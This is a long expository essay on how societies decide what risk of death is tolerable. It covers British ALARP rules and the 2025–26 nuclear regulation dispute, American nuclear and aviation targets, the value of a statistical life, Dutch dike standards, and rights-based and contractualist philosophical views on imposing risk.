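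Suppose an accident would kill ten people, and a safeguard cuts its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for 25 years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. At £2 million, a round figure for today, and without discounting future years, the calculation is:

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 deaths × 25 years = 0.0225 deaths prevented

0.0225 × £2 million = £45,000

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard if it cost more than £45,000. With a factor of two, the company should spend up to £90,000, and with a factor of ten, up to £450,000, which is £20 million for each expected death prevented. A safeguard costing £300,000 would therefore be justified with a factor of ten but not with a factor of two. A person who was always within reach of the accident would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public, so there is a good case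 for using ten.

Once the company has installed the safeguard, another tenfold reduction is worth only £4,500, because less risk remains. Even with a factor of ten, the company need not spend more than £45,000 on it. The test therefore limits further spending, provided someone does the calculation. But ONR treats such calculations only as supporting evidence. They cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and most ALARP arguments include no calculation.

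### The American nuclear safety goals

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in a policy statement in 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The aim was that reactors should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. The NRC defined "significant" as a fraction of the risks those people already faced:

- A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans' risk from other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal was 1 in 2 million.
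- Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the goal was 1 in 500,000.

These goals are stricter than HSE's upper limit, but they apply to the average person near the plant, whereas HSE's limit protects the most exposed people. They also cover only deaths, not the loss of a town to contamination. Because deaths are difficult to predict, NRC staff mostly use simpler measures, including a goal that serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A country with about 95 reactors that only just met this goal would have such an accident roughly once a century.

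The goals are not conditions of a licence. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. Beyond that level, the NRC can generally order improvements at an existing plant only if they substantially increase safety and justify their cost. An American operator that has met its requirements therefore has no general duty, unlike a British operator, to keep looking for ways to make accidents less likely. American rules have included such a duty for routine radiation doses, called "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

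### The aviation target

The certification rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The guidance issued with the rules translates this as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators in Europe and the United States derived the number as follows:

1. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
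2. About 10% of these accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours.
3. A new design should be no worse than this, so all its system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
4. Nobody could check that total until every system had been analysed, so regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic.
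5. Dividing the total equally among them gives each one a limit of one per billion hours.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour thus applies to each type of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 3,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year, and all 100 types of failure are exactly at the limit. System failures would then cause a catastrophe in the fleet almost every year. Real fleets have far fewer, partly because most types of failure are well below the limit and partly because the rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

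The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If designers had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit for each would have been ten times stricter. The starting point was also a record of past accidents rather than a judgement about what risk passengers should have to accept. The method shows that a new aircraft should be no more dangerous than its predecessors, if engineers can verify such small probabilities.

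### The dispute over ALARP

Britain began to reconsider its own approach in 2025. The government wanted new reactors, but British ones were among the most expensive in the world. It appointed a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In November the taskforce published *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which argued that ALARP had come to work as a "ratchet" and that companies and inspectors concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

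The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) translated the Health and Safety Executive's risk bands into nine numerical targets, each with an upper "basic safety level" and a lower "basic safety objective". The clearest example is the target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give its neighbours in normal operation. ONR started from the broadly acceptable risk of death, one in a million per year. It then assumed, as radiation regulators usually do, that even small doses raise the risk of fatal cancer in proportion, by 5% per sievert. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives an objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

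The taskforce also found that ONR's predecessor had lowered some objectives in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had not changed significantly. Operators had done better than they had to, and the regulator then expected the improvement from everyone. ONR replied that inspectors use its objectives only to decide when to stop asking for more. The taskforce answered that companies treat them as requirements, because adding another safeguard is usually easier than arguing with an inspector.

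It gave examples from the British assessment of a Japanese-designed reactor, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Inspectors questioned how high the design lifted spent fuel, and one alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The designers also added costly air filters that reduced the radiation dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

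Under the 5% assumption, and taking the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters would reduce a neighbour's risk of death by about 1 in 200 million a year. If 1,000 neighbours benefited for 60 years, the reduction would be worth about £600 at £2 million per death, or £6,000 with a disproportion factor of ten. So the legal test did not require the filters, but nobody applied it firmly enough. The taskforce found that companies seldom compare costs with benefits in numbers.

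Even so, the taskforce also proposed that Parliament replace the gross disproportion test with a duty to do what is "proportionate", and that regulators treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless they have strong reasons not to. It relied partly on a 2011 Supreme Court case in which Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on similar wording in an older law, the Factories Act 1961. Lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the change would also apply far beyond nuclear power. Nail was writing for Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed substantially the same wording to the taskforce.

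The UK government's first step, *Ways of Working* (2025), which it agreed with industry and regulators, created no new legal duties. It restated that the law does not require eliminating risk at any cost, and urged both sides to agree when "enough evidence is enough". Under it, a company should need less evidence to show that it has done enough if the risk would be hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. The government went further in March 2026, when its formal response to the taskforce, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), backed the taskforce's recommendations in principle. Ministers told Parliament that an independent panel would review the tolerability framework.

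At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how the government defines risk were more than 90 days late.

Meanwhile, ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) renames the objectives "regulatory focus levels". Inspectors are not to view these levels as targets, and operators may choose their own measures of risk. But the draft keeps HSE's yearly limits, and the duty to reduce risks to ALARP still applies below the focus levels. It also keeps the standard that accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people should happen less than once in 100,000 years. Public consultation closed on 18 September, and the final version is expected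 in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

The United States has challenged the science behind such rules as well as their application. An executive order of May 2025 called the assumption that every dose does harm flawed, and directed the NRC to reconsider that assumption and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered the Department of Energy to stop using ALARA. A fixed limit would give operators certainty, but it would also let them ignore cheap ways to reduce doses already below the limit. The taskforce did not ask Britain to follow, and acknowledged that the international radiation protection community still supports the assumption that every dose does harm as the best available tool, despite uncertainty about very low doses.

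Defenders of the British system dispute that safety rules are the reason reactors are expensive. In *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape* (2025), Dorfman objected that the taskforce had announced its conclusion before it began, without evidence that regulation had caused the delays rather than incompetent builders and faulty designs. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex added that the government had never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect the government is partly protecting the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines.

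Gross disproportion can also be defended directly, because estimates of rare accidents can be badly wrong. HSE deliberately tilts its framework towards safety for that reason. The company that saves money by leaving out a safeguard is usually not the one that suffers if the estimate is too low. A duty based on simple proportion could still allow for uncertainty, but it would leave more room for argument about how large the allowance should be.

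The taskforce has shown that some demands were excessive, and the 2006 reductions support its claim of a ratchet. It has not shown how much these demands add to the cost of a British reactor. Its best examples concern tiny doses in normal operation, where a mistake by the regulator costs money. They provide much less reason to relax the standards for severe accidents, which would harm far more people and whose probabilities are harder to estimate.

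### Do familiar risks justify new ones?

HSE, the NRC and the aviation authorities based their risk figures on dangers that people already faced. The taskforce did the same when it compared a nuclear site's emissions with a transatlantic flight. This reasoning is attractive because it treats equal risks consistently. If people live with a one-in-a-million risk from household electricity, it would be odd to spend large sums removing an equal risk from a power station.

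People may put up with a risk because they chose it, because they gain from it, or because they had no alternative. A miner who accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of death may have needed the wage. That acceptance is no evidence that the risk was fair, let alone that it is acceptable to impose it on other people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive partly recognised this in 1992, when it noted that people demand much lower risks from dangers that others impose on them. Its risk limit for the public reflects this by being ten times lower than its limit for workers, but facts about mining or traffic deaths cannot determine whether it should be ten times lower or a hundred.

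Limits borrowed from other risks also go out of date. When HSE compared its public limit with the risk on the roads, more than 5,000 people a year died in traffic accidents in Britain. About 1,600 a year die now, or roughly 1 in 40,000 people. If the road comparison were the real basis of the limit, the limit should now be about four times stricter, yet ONR's 2026 draft keeps it at 1 in 10,000. A limit for each plant also doesn't control the total risk, because a household near five sites could face a risk just below the limit from each.

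Comparisons still help people understand a risk figure. The woman downwind can learn that her risk from the plant is about one-fifth of her risk on the roads, but this does not explain why she should bear it. HSE justifies the risk by the benefits of the activity and the assurance that the company is doing everything reasonably practicable to protect her. The limits serve the narrower purpose of stopping a company from using large benefits to justify a very high risk to a few people, and of helping inspectors decide when their time would be better spent on something else.

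### Who should set the limits

The chlorine company should not decide how much risk is tolerable, because it saves money by leaving out safeguards. A competitor that spent more on safety would also be at a disadvantage unless every company had to meet the same standard. The company knows its plant better than any inspector, which is a good reason for it to write the safety report. But the regulator judges that report by a standard the company did not write, and a court can overrule them both.

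It is less obvious that a regulator should write the standard. Inspectors know how valves and reactors fail, but this does not qualify them to decide how many deaths a country should risk for its electricity. HSE itself held that the people who bear a risk should ultimately judge whether it is tolerable, and that society should settle the matter through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. The taskforce concluded that ministers should define what is tolerable, partly because ONR may not consider the carbon dioxide and air pollution from the gas that the country would burn without a reactor. The German phase-out showed that such effects can kill many people, and only a government can weigh them across the whole energy system.

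Ministers have their own interests, however. The British government promotes nuclear power and wants its projects finished quickly. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, considers whether the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. A minister who could loosen the definition of tolerable risk while a particular reactor was awaiting approval would have much the same conflict of interest as the reactor's operator.

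The danger is smaller if ministers set the limits for all plants in advance, publish their reasons and answer for them in Parliament, while an independent regulator decides whether each plant meets the limits. Canvey Island came close to this arrangement, because experts estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it and ministers said openly that they would tolerate it. But Canvey's residents had only the same vote as everyone else in the country, most of whom lived nowhere near the tanks.

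## Accepting risk when expected benefits exceed expected harm

HSE's upper limits on risk protect the residents of places like Canvey Island no matter how useful the nearby plants are. Many economists, and some philosophers, think such fixed limits lead to more deaths. They think a government should list the benefits and harms of each option, multiply each by its probability, and choose the option with the largest surplus of benefit over harm. Under this approach, no risk to one person would be too high in itself if others gained enough from it.

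### The case for counting totals

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes, which cost the same. The first would halve the risk to 100 people who live beside an old factory and each face a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year, twice HSE's limit for the public. The second would halve the risk to a million road users, from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 100,000.

100 × (1/5,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.01 deaths prevented per year

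1,000,000 × (1/50,000 − 1/100,000) = 10 deaths prevented per year

A government that insists on the limit has to choose the factory, and about ten people it could have saved then die on the roads each year. Nobody will ever know which road deaths it could have prevented, but each of those people loses as much as a neighbour of the factory would. If every life counts equally, the government should choose the roads.

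The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to think this is also fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they knew their place in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. They would choose the rules with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000,100 people in the example would therefore choose the road programme.

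Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, argued that real societies often choose the factory. In their view, people worry too much about rare but striking dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and too little about cars and diet. They added that spending to reduce a risk is likely to be extravagant when the people who bear the risk do not share the cost.

The argument works only if the money goes where it saves more lives. A government with one budget for factories and roads can realistically do this. But if the chlorine company leaves out a valve, the savings go to its owners or customers, and no road becomes safer. Defenders of that choice then have to argue that the extra income is worth more than the extra safety, which is harder than arguing that one programme saves more lives than another.

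### Starr's attempt to read acceptable risk from behaviour

To weigh income against safety, a government needs to know how much benefit justifies a given risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from what people already did. He assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and deaths by trial and error, and that accident statistics would therefore reveal them.

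Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages. For other activities, Starr set the risk of death per hour of exposure against an estimate of the yearly benefit per person in dollars. The voluntary activities included hunting, skiing and smoking, and the involuntary ones included the use of electricity. Three patterns emerged:

- People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
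- The risk they accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with eight times the risk.
- The risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with the same data and could not reproduce the original results. Because most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger, they subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, and the cubic relationship became almost a straight line. For voluntary activities, risk rose as benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, it rose as benefit to about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three points because the fourth, natural disasters, had no benefit to measure. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

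The benefit estimates were also fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by asking how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an estimate based on the industry's sales would be no more than about $100. They still thought people accept more risk when they have some control over it, and they noted that Starr had stated the results more cautiously than many who cited them. The direction of Starr's main finding is therefore plausible, but the factor of 1,000 is not a sound basis for setting a standard.

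Even with better data, Starr's method would have had the same weakness as HSE's comparisons with mining and traffic deaths, because accepting a risk does not make it fair. Accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, which may differ from how dangerous people believed it to be. Many smokers in the 1960s, for example, had started before doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer. For involuntary risks, the records mostly reflect what companies and governments imposed.

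### What a value of a statistical life measures

Economists now usually weigh deaths against money using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying next year, and each would pay $800 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $8 million. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes the ideal version as a ballot. Each household learns how a programme would affect its safety and that of people it cares about, then writes down the most it would pay for the programme. The agency adds up the amounts.

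Surveys resemble this ballot, but respondents handle small probabilities badly. Many offer nearly the same sum to remove a risk one-tenth as large, which makes the calculated value of a statistical life almost ten times higher. Economists therefore also compare the wages of workers with similar education, experience and duties to estimate how much more the dangerous jobs pay. If jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pay $800 more a year, the value is again $8 million.

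The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* explains the theory behind this method, which is that workers in a fully functioning market receive enough extra pay to make them willing to bear the risk. Real labour markets can differ from the theory. Otway and Cohen found that larger American coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones although they had fewer accidents. Statisticians can try to correct for the size of the mine, but it is harder to correct for miners who did not know the danger or had no other work, so this method shares Starr's problem.

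The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a person. Someone who would pay $800 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk has not agreed to die for $8 million, and probably would not agree at any price. The figure also doesn't determine whether all lives count equally. Rich people can pay more for safety, so a government that used each group's own figure would spend more to protect the rich. Most governments make the ethical choice to use one figure for everyone.

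Above all, putting a monetary value on a death does not show that anyone consented to the risk. At £2 million per death, the 1 in 200,000 annual risk to the woman downwind of the chlorine plant counts as a cost of £10 a year. An analyst can include that £10 without anyone paying her. The amount also reflects what people would typically pay to remove such a risk, and she might want much more to accept it.

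### Van Dantzig's dikes

The Netherlands has used this kind of reasoning to decide how high its dikes should be. In February 1953 a storm flooded the southwest of the country and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a commission, which asked mathematicians for help. One of them was David van Dantzig, whose paper *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) worked out the height at which to stop raising the dikes.

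Dutch engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Tide records at Hook of Holland suggested that there was no practical upper limit. Instead, the probability that the sea would exceed a given height in any year halved with roughly every 20 to 25 centimetres. Every dike therefore leaves some risk. In its simplest form, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Let p₀ be the present yearly probability of a flood. If engineers raise the dike by X metres, the probability falls to p = p₀e^(−aX), where a measures how fast it falls with height.
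2. The work costs I₀ + kX, a fixed sum plus k for each metre.
3. A flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, so the expected loss is pV a year. At a discount rate of d, a fund of pV/d would cover these losses for ever.
4. The total cost is therefore I₀ + kX + p₀e^(−aX)V/d.
5. A little more height adds to the cost of building at a rate of k per metre and reduces the expected loss at a rate of apV/d per metre. The total is lowest where the two are equal, k = apV/d.
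6. Solving for p gives the best remaining flood probability, p = kd/(aV).

The country should raise a dike until the probability of a flood is so low that another centimetre would cost more than it saves in expected damage. It should therefore accept a higher probability where dikes are expensive, and a lower one where a flood would destroy more.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a university teaching text, gives the commission's figures for South Holland. The property was worth 24.2 billion guilders, and each metre of added dike height cost 40.1 million. Van Dantzig subtracted the growth of wealth from the interest rate to get a discount rate of 1.5% a year. The value of *a* was about 3.03 per metre.

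p = (40.1 million × 0.015) / (3.03 × 24.2 billion) ≈ 0.000008

That is about 1 in 125,000 a year, which requires a dike 5.83 metres high. The model starts with a dike of 3.25 metres, which the sea would overtop about once in 50 years. Raising it would cost a little over 210 million guilders and cut the expected loss from about 485 million guilders a year to about 200,000.

The formula depends on some awkward choices. Doubling the discount rate doubles the acceptable flood probability, and van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment". He also had to decide how to account for deaths, since V covered only property and economic disruption. Doubling V would halve the acceptable probability but add only about 23 centimetres to the dike. Based on the losses of 1953, doubling V would also value each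 life at roughly a million guilders, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. Using a value that people would accept would add about a centimetre, which seemed absurd. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the multiplier for V.

The authorities required South Holland's dikes to withstand water levels that the sea would exceed once in 10,000 years, rather than adopting the calculated optimum directly. They expected the dikes to fail even less often than that. But the model included only water that comes over the top, and dikes also fail when water seeps through or under them. According to TU Delft, later studies found that river dikes built for a once-in-1,250-years water level often had a flood probability of about 1 in 100 a year.

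The economist Eijgenraam corrected another part of the model in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), calling van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returned to the same flood probability after each round of building. In a growing economy there is more to lose each year, so the probability has to keep falling. The formula itself halves the optimal flood probability when the property doubles in value.

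### A minimum for every person

The Dutch still use cost-benefit analysis, but since 2017 they have combined it with a limit on individual risk. According to ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, nobody behind the main dikes should face a risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit is ten times stricter than HSE's general limit for the public. Analysts also calculate the economically optimal level of protection, valuing each death at €6.7 million, and the stricter result applies. The individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the dike segments.

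The limit can require more spending on dikes than the cost-benefit calculation justifies, as an invented example shows. Fifty people live in a small, deep polder, an area of land below the water level outside. A flood would kill five of them, a loss valued at €33.5 million, and destroy property worth €16.5 million, so V is €50 million. Suppose a metre of dike costs €5 million, a is 3 per metre and the discount rate is 1.5%. The economically best flood probability is then 1 in 2,000 a year. Each resident has a one in ten chance of dying in a flood, so the individual risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the limit.

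To meet the limit, engineers have to add about 54 centimetres. This costs €2.7 million and avoids expected losses worth €1.3 million. At €6.7 million per death, the extra €1.4 million could prevent about a fifth of an expected death elsewhere. The extra spending is a modest price for the assurance that the state will not leave anyone in much greater danger because few people live nearby, although a person who counts only totals would call it a waste.

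The limit is not yet met everywhere. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, the government's account of its flood policy, promises this protection to everyone by 2050. In 2020 about 80% of the nine million people behind the main defences had it, and the government expects only about 82% to have it by 2029.

### Are fifty deaths at once worse than fifty separate deaths?

Hansson uses two choices to test the rule of minimising expected harm:

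| Choice | Option | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies | 0.001 |
| Disaster | 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die | 0.0005 |
| Unequal burden | One person faces a 0.9 chance of death | 0.9 |
| Unequal burden | A hundred people each face a 0.01 chance of death | 1 |

In the disaster case, anyone who counts all deaths equally has to choose the small chance of killing fifty. Hansson objects that this rules out making a special effort to avoid large disasters, which is a common and apparently reasonable kind of caution.

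Defenders reply that this caution causes more deaths. If 100,000 towns faced the choice every year, the cautious option would kill about 100 people a year and the other about 50. The victims of the cautious option would die one at a time and attract less attention, but dying alone is no better for the victim than dying with 49 others. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) pointed out in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* that most premature deaths do not occur in collective disasters. A government that preferred the cautious option would have to treat 50 deaths in one disaster as worse than 100 separate deaths.

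One large accident should sometimes count as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. An accident that kills fifty people in one village may also close its school and drive out the survivors. Van Dantzig noted that if a flood covered enough of the Netherlands, the Dutch would lack the resources to reclaim the land, and the loss would rise sharply. Those who defend weighing expected benefits against expected harm can add this further damage to the harm. This works if someone can estimate the damage, but van Dantzig thought nobody could do so for a national catastrophe.

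Giving extra weight to all accidents that kill many people is harder to defend. TU Delft mentions a version of the dike model that squares the damage. If deaths were counted this way, fifty in one accident would count as much as 2,500 separate deaths, and a government would let hundreds of people die separately to prevent one such accident. The Dutch made a more limited adjustment by tightening the standards for six dike segments where a flood could kill unusually many people.

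Van Dantzig also doubted whether society takes enough comparable risks for averages to be a sensible guide. It probably does for chemical plants and dikes, since a country has many of them and good luck in one place tends to offset bad luck in another. This reasoning fails when a single loss would be too large to recover from, as economists who model human extinction have to recognise.

### When one person bears most of the risk

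The second choice is harder for the defenders to justify. Exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death causes fewer deaths on average, but that person will almost certainly die so that a hundred others can avoid a much smaller risk.

Harsanyi's argument is one reply. If 101 people had an equal chance of being in any position, each would have a 0.89% chance of dying under the first option and 0.99% under the second, so all of them would choose the first in advance. That would be a good answer if a lottery then picked the victim. In practice, a government usually knows who lives beside the plant, and that person never had an equal chance of living elsewhere.

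Economists have a better reply, which is to add up what people would pay to avoid a risk or accept to bear it, rather than expected deaths. At $8 million per death, a 0.9 chance of death would count as $7.2 million, but hardly anyone would take that risk for that sum. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks and does not apply to one this large. An analyst who asked what the victim would demand would therefore reject the first option. This protects people from near-certain death but not from a risk of 1 in 5,000, which many people would accept if someone offered them money.

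The amount of expected harm also matters. In Hansson's example, sharing the risk equally adds a tenth of an expected death. If each of the hundred people faced a 0.05 chance of death instead, sharing would add more than four expected deaths, and many people who favoured it before would hesitate. Unequal burdens therefore seem to deserve extra, but not unlimited, weight. One contribution to Regulation's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) makes a similar point against the critic Steven Kelman, who held that some entitlements outweigh ordinary gains in living standards. When workers lose their jobs because of measures to clean the air, both sides may claim an entitlement, and the number of jobs and amount of pollution at stake still matter.

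In *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money*, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed giving such weight to people who have not consented to a risk, so that their safety counts for more than the ordinary economic interests of whoever imposes it. Britain's gross disproportion test has much the same effect. Such a weight meets part of the objection, but the analysis itself cannot determine its size, just as van Dantzig could not derive the multiplier for lives. With a weight of ten, the risk to the woman downwind would count as £100 a year instead of £10, and the company could still impose it without asking her.

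## The right not to be put at risk, and when it may be overridden

The woman downwind of the chlorine plant can object that the company has no right to put her at risk, however much weight an analyst gives to that risk. She has a right not to be killed to save other people money, and many philosophers think that this right also gives her some protection against the risk of death. The difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk.

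### Nozick's question

Killing an innocent person violates that person's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked "how slight a probability" of such a harm would violate them too. If any probability at all would, nobody may drive through a town, because each journey slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right this strict would make human society impossible.

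Nozick was unconvinced by the obvious alternative, a probability cut-off, such as one in a million, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even "a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights. If a theory sets no minimum size of harm, it is not obvious why it should set a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm differs from a slight harm, but argues that a theory of rights provides no basis of its own for setting either minimum.

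A cut-off is also easy to evade. The woman's risk is five in a million a year. If the company split its plant among six firms, each would expose her to a risk of less than one in a million, but she would be no safer.

Some philosophers doubt that a risk on its own harms anyone, since most people who live with a small risk never suffer the accident. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out Stephen Perry's argument for this view. Suppose a toxin in the air of a workplace makes about a quarter of the men there seriously ill. Each man either has the physical traits that make him vulnerable or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group and has no bearing on what will happen to any one man. Perry therefore denies that a risk is itself a harm, though the philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks it is. Perry still holds that imposing a risk can violate someone's rights, because people have an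 interest in the security of their lives as well as in staying alive. On either view, the company could wrong the woman even if the tank never leaks.

### Hansson's criterion

Hansson starts from the act of imposing a risk rather than from how large the risk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares dropping a brick from a tall building onto somebody below with dropping one without checking whether anyone is there. The moral difference between these acts is not just a difference in probability. Similarly, supporters of nuclear power tend to stress how small the risk is, while opponents question whether anyone should risk a catastrophe at all.

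Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The task is then to find the exceptions, which Hansson calls the exemption problem. He reaches his own answer by correcting a series of simpler rules:

1. *A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it.* This lets a company endanger one person for the gain of others, which is the fault critics find in cost-benefit analysis.
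2. *The benefit has to go to the exposed person.* This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for the people it endangers.
3. *People may also exchange the same risk.* Drivers can now endanger one another, since each gains from being free to drive. But suppose you live beside a factory whose product you never use, while its customers live beside a factory that supplies you. Each side gains from the arrangement, yet the rule forbids it because the risks are different.
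4. *The risk has to belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This allows the exchange between the factories. It would also allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort.
5. *The system also has to be equitable.* Each exposed person is entitled to a fair share of its advantages.

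The fifth rule, Hansson's criterion, requires the chlorine company to show why this particular woman should be exposed to the risk, whereas a cost-benefit test requires it to show that the risk is worth taking.

Steigleder offers a different solution, also based on rights. A person's right to safety has to be weighed against other people's right to act, so he considers what would happen if a kind of risk were generally banned or generally permitted. If a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much, they may impose the risk without special justification. If general permission would endanger people's well-being too much, anyone who imposes the risk needs sufficient reasons. Cycling through a town is plausibly a risk of the first kind, which explains why a cyclist needs no safety case. Storing 30 tonnes of chlorine is plausibly a risk of the second kind, but Steigleder's test leaves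 open which reasons would be sufficient. Hansson's criterion gives at least the outline of an answer.

### What would fail the criterion

Even if the woman downwind never uses the company's chlorine, she probably benefits from power stations, railways and refineries that put the people living beside them at risk. If she has ordinary access to these benefits, and the other risks are spread reasonably evenly, the company can argue that her exposure is part of a fair exchange.

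That argument would fail if the system left her worse off overall, for example if she lived beside several hazardous sites but was too poor to buy much of what they produce. It would also fail if she gained a little while people who gained far more bore almost none of the risk. Finally, it would fail for any risk that the company could remove cheaply but keeps to save money, because a fair system does not need her to bear that risk.

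Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and its main weakness is that he does not say how much the system includes. If it includes all of industrial society, a company could defend almost any plant, because nearly everyone is better off than they would be without that society. If it includes only one plant and its neighbours, few plants would pass. A sensible application would add up all the risks that others impose on a person and the benefits she receives from them, then compare her position with other people's. This is possible in principle, but regulators normally assess one site at a time.

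Hansson also says the right is overridden, not cancelled. This is a good reason to think the company still has duties to the woman after it has justified the plant, such as to keep trying to reduce the risk and to help her if an accident injures her.

### What each person could reasonably reject

*So severe and close restraint*, a paper on public health emergencies, reports a more general form of the objection to adding up benefits, which is that cost-benefit analysis permits policies that nobody could justify to each person they affect. Contractualism makes this kind of justification the test of right and wrong. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

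Under contractualism, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and nobody may add up the objections of a group. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his objection is far stronger than that of any one of the ten million.

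Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison in cases of risk. Suppose a government plans to repair the roads in a region of a million people. Everyone will travel more easily for decades, but the construction traffic will seriously injure about a hundred people, and nobody can tell in advance who.

Each inhabitant gets easier travel and a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury. If the repairs are judged by these prospects, nobody can reasonably reject them as long as the easier travel is worth the risk to each person. If they are judged by outcomes, about a hundred people will lose far more than any single traveller gains. Nobody knows who these people will be, but it is practically certain that there will be some. Since the travellers' gains may not be added together, the victims' objection outweighs any one traveller's claim, and the government has to leave the roads unrepaired.

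The two methods also differ in how they treat concentrated risks. If all hundred injuries fell on 1,000 road builders, each builder would face a 1 in 10 chance of injury and have a strong objection beforehand. A cost-benefit analyst who counted only totals would see no change, because there would still be a hundred injuries.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, collects the main cases for judging risks by people's prospects and for judging them by outcomes. In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's case, which supports judging by outcomes, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer's risk is 1%, so judged by prospects each has an objection only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave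 the mine there. That seems wrong, because one of them will suffer the full injury. Judging by prospects also seems to permit forcing a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments, since everyone is more likely to benefit from the research than to be chosen.

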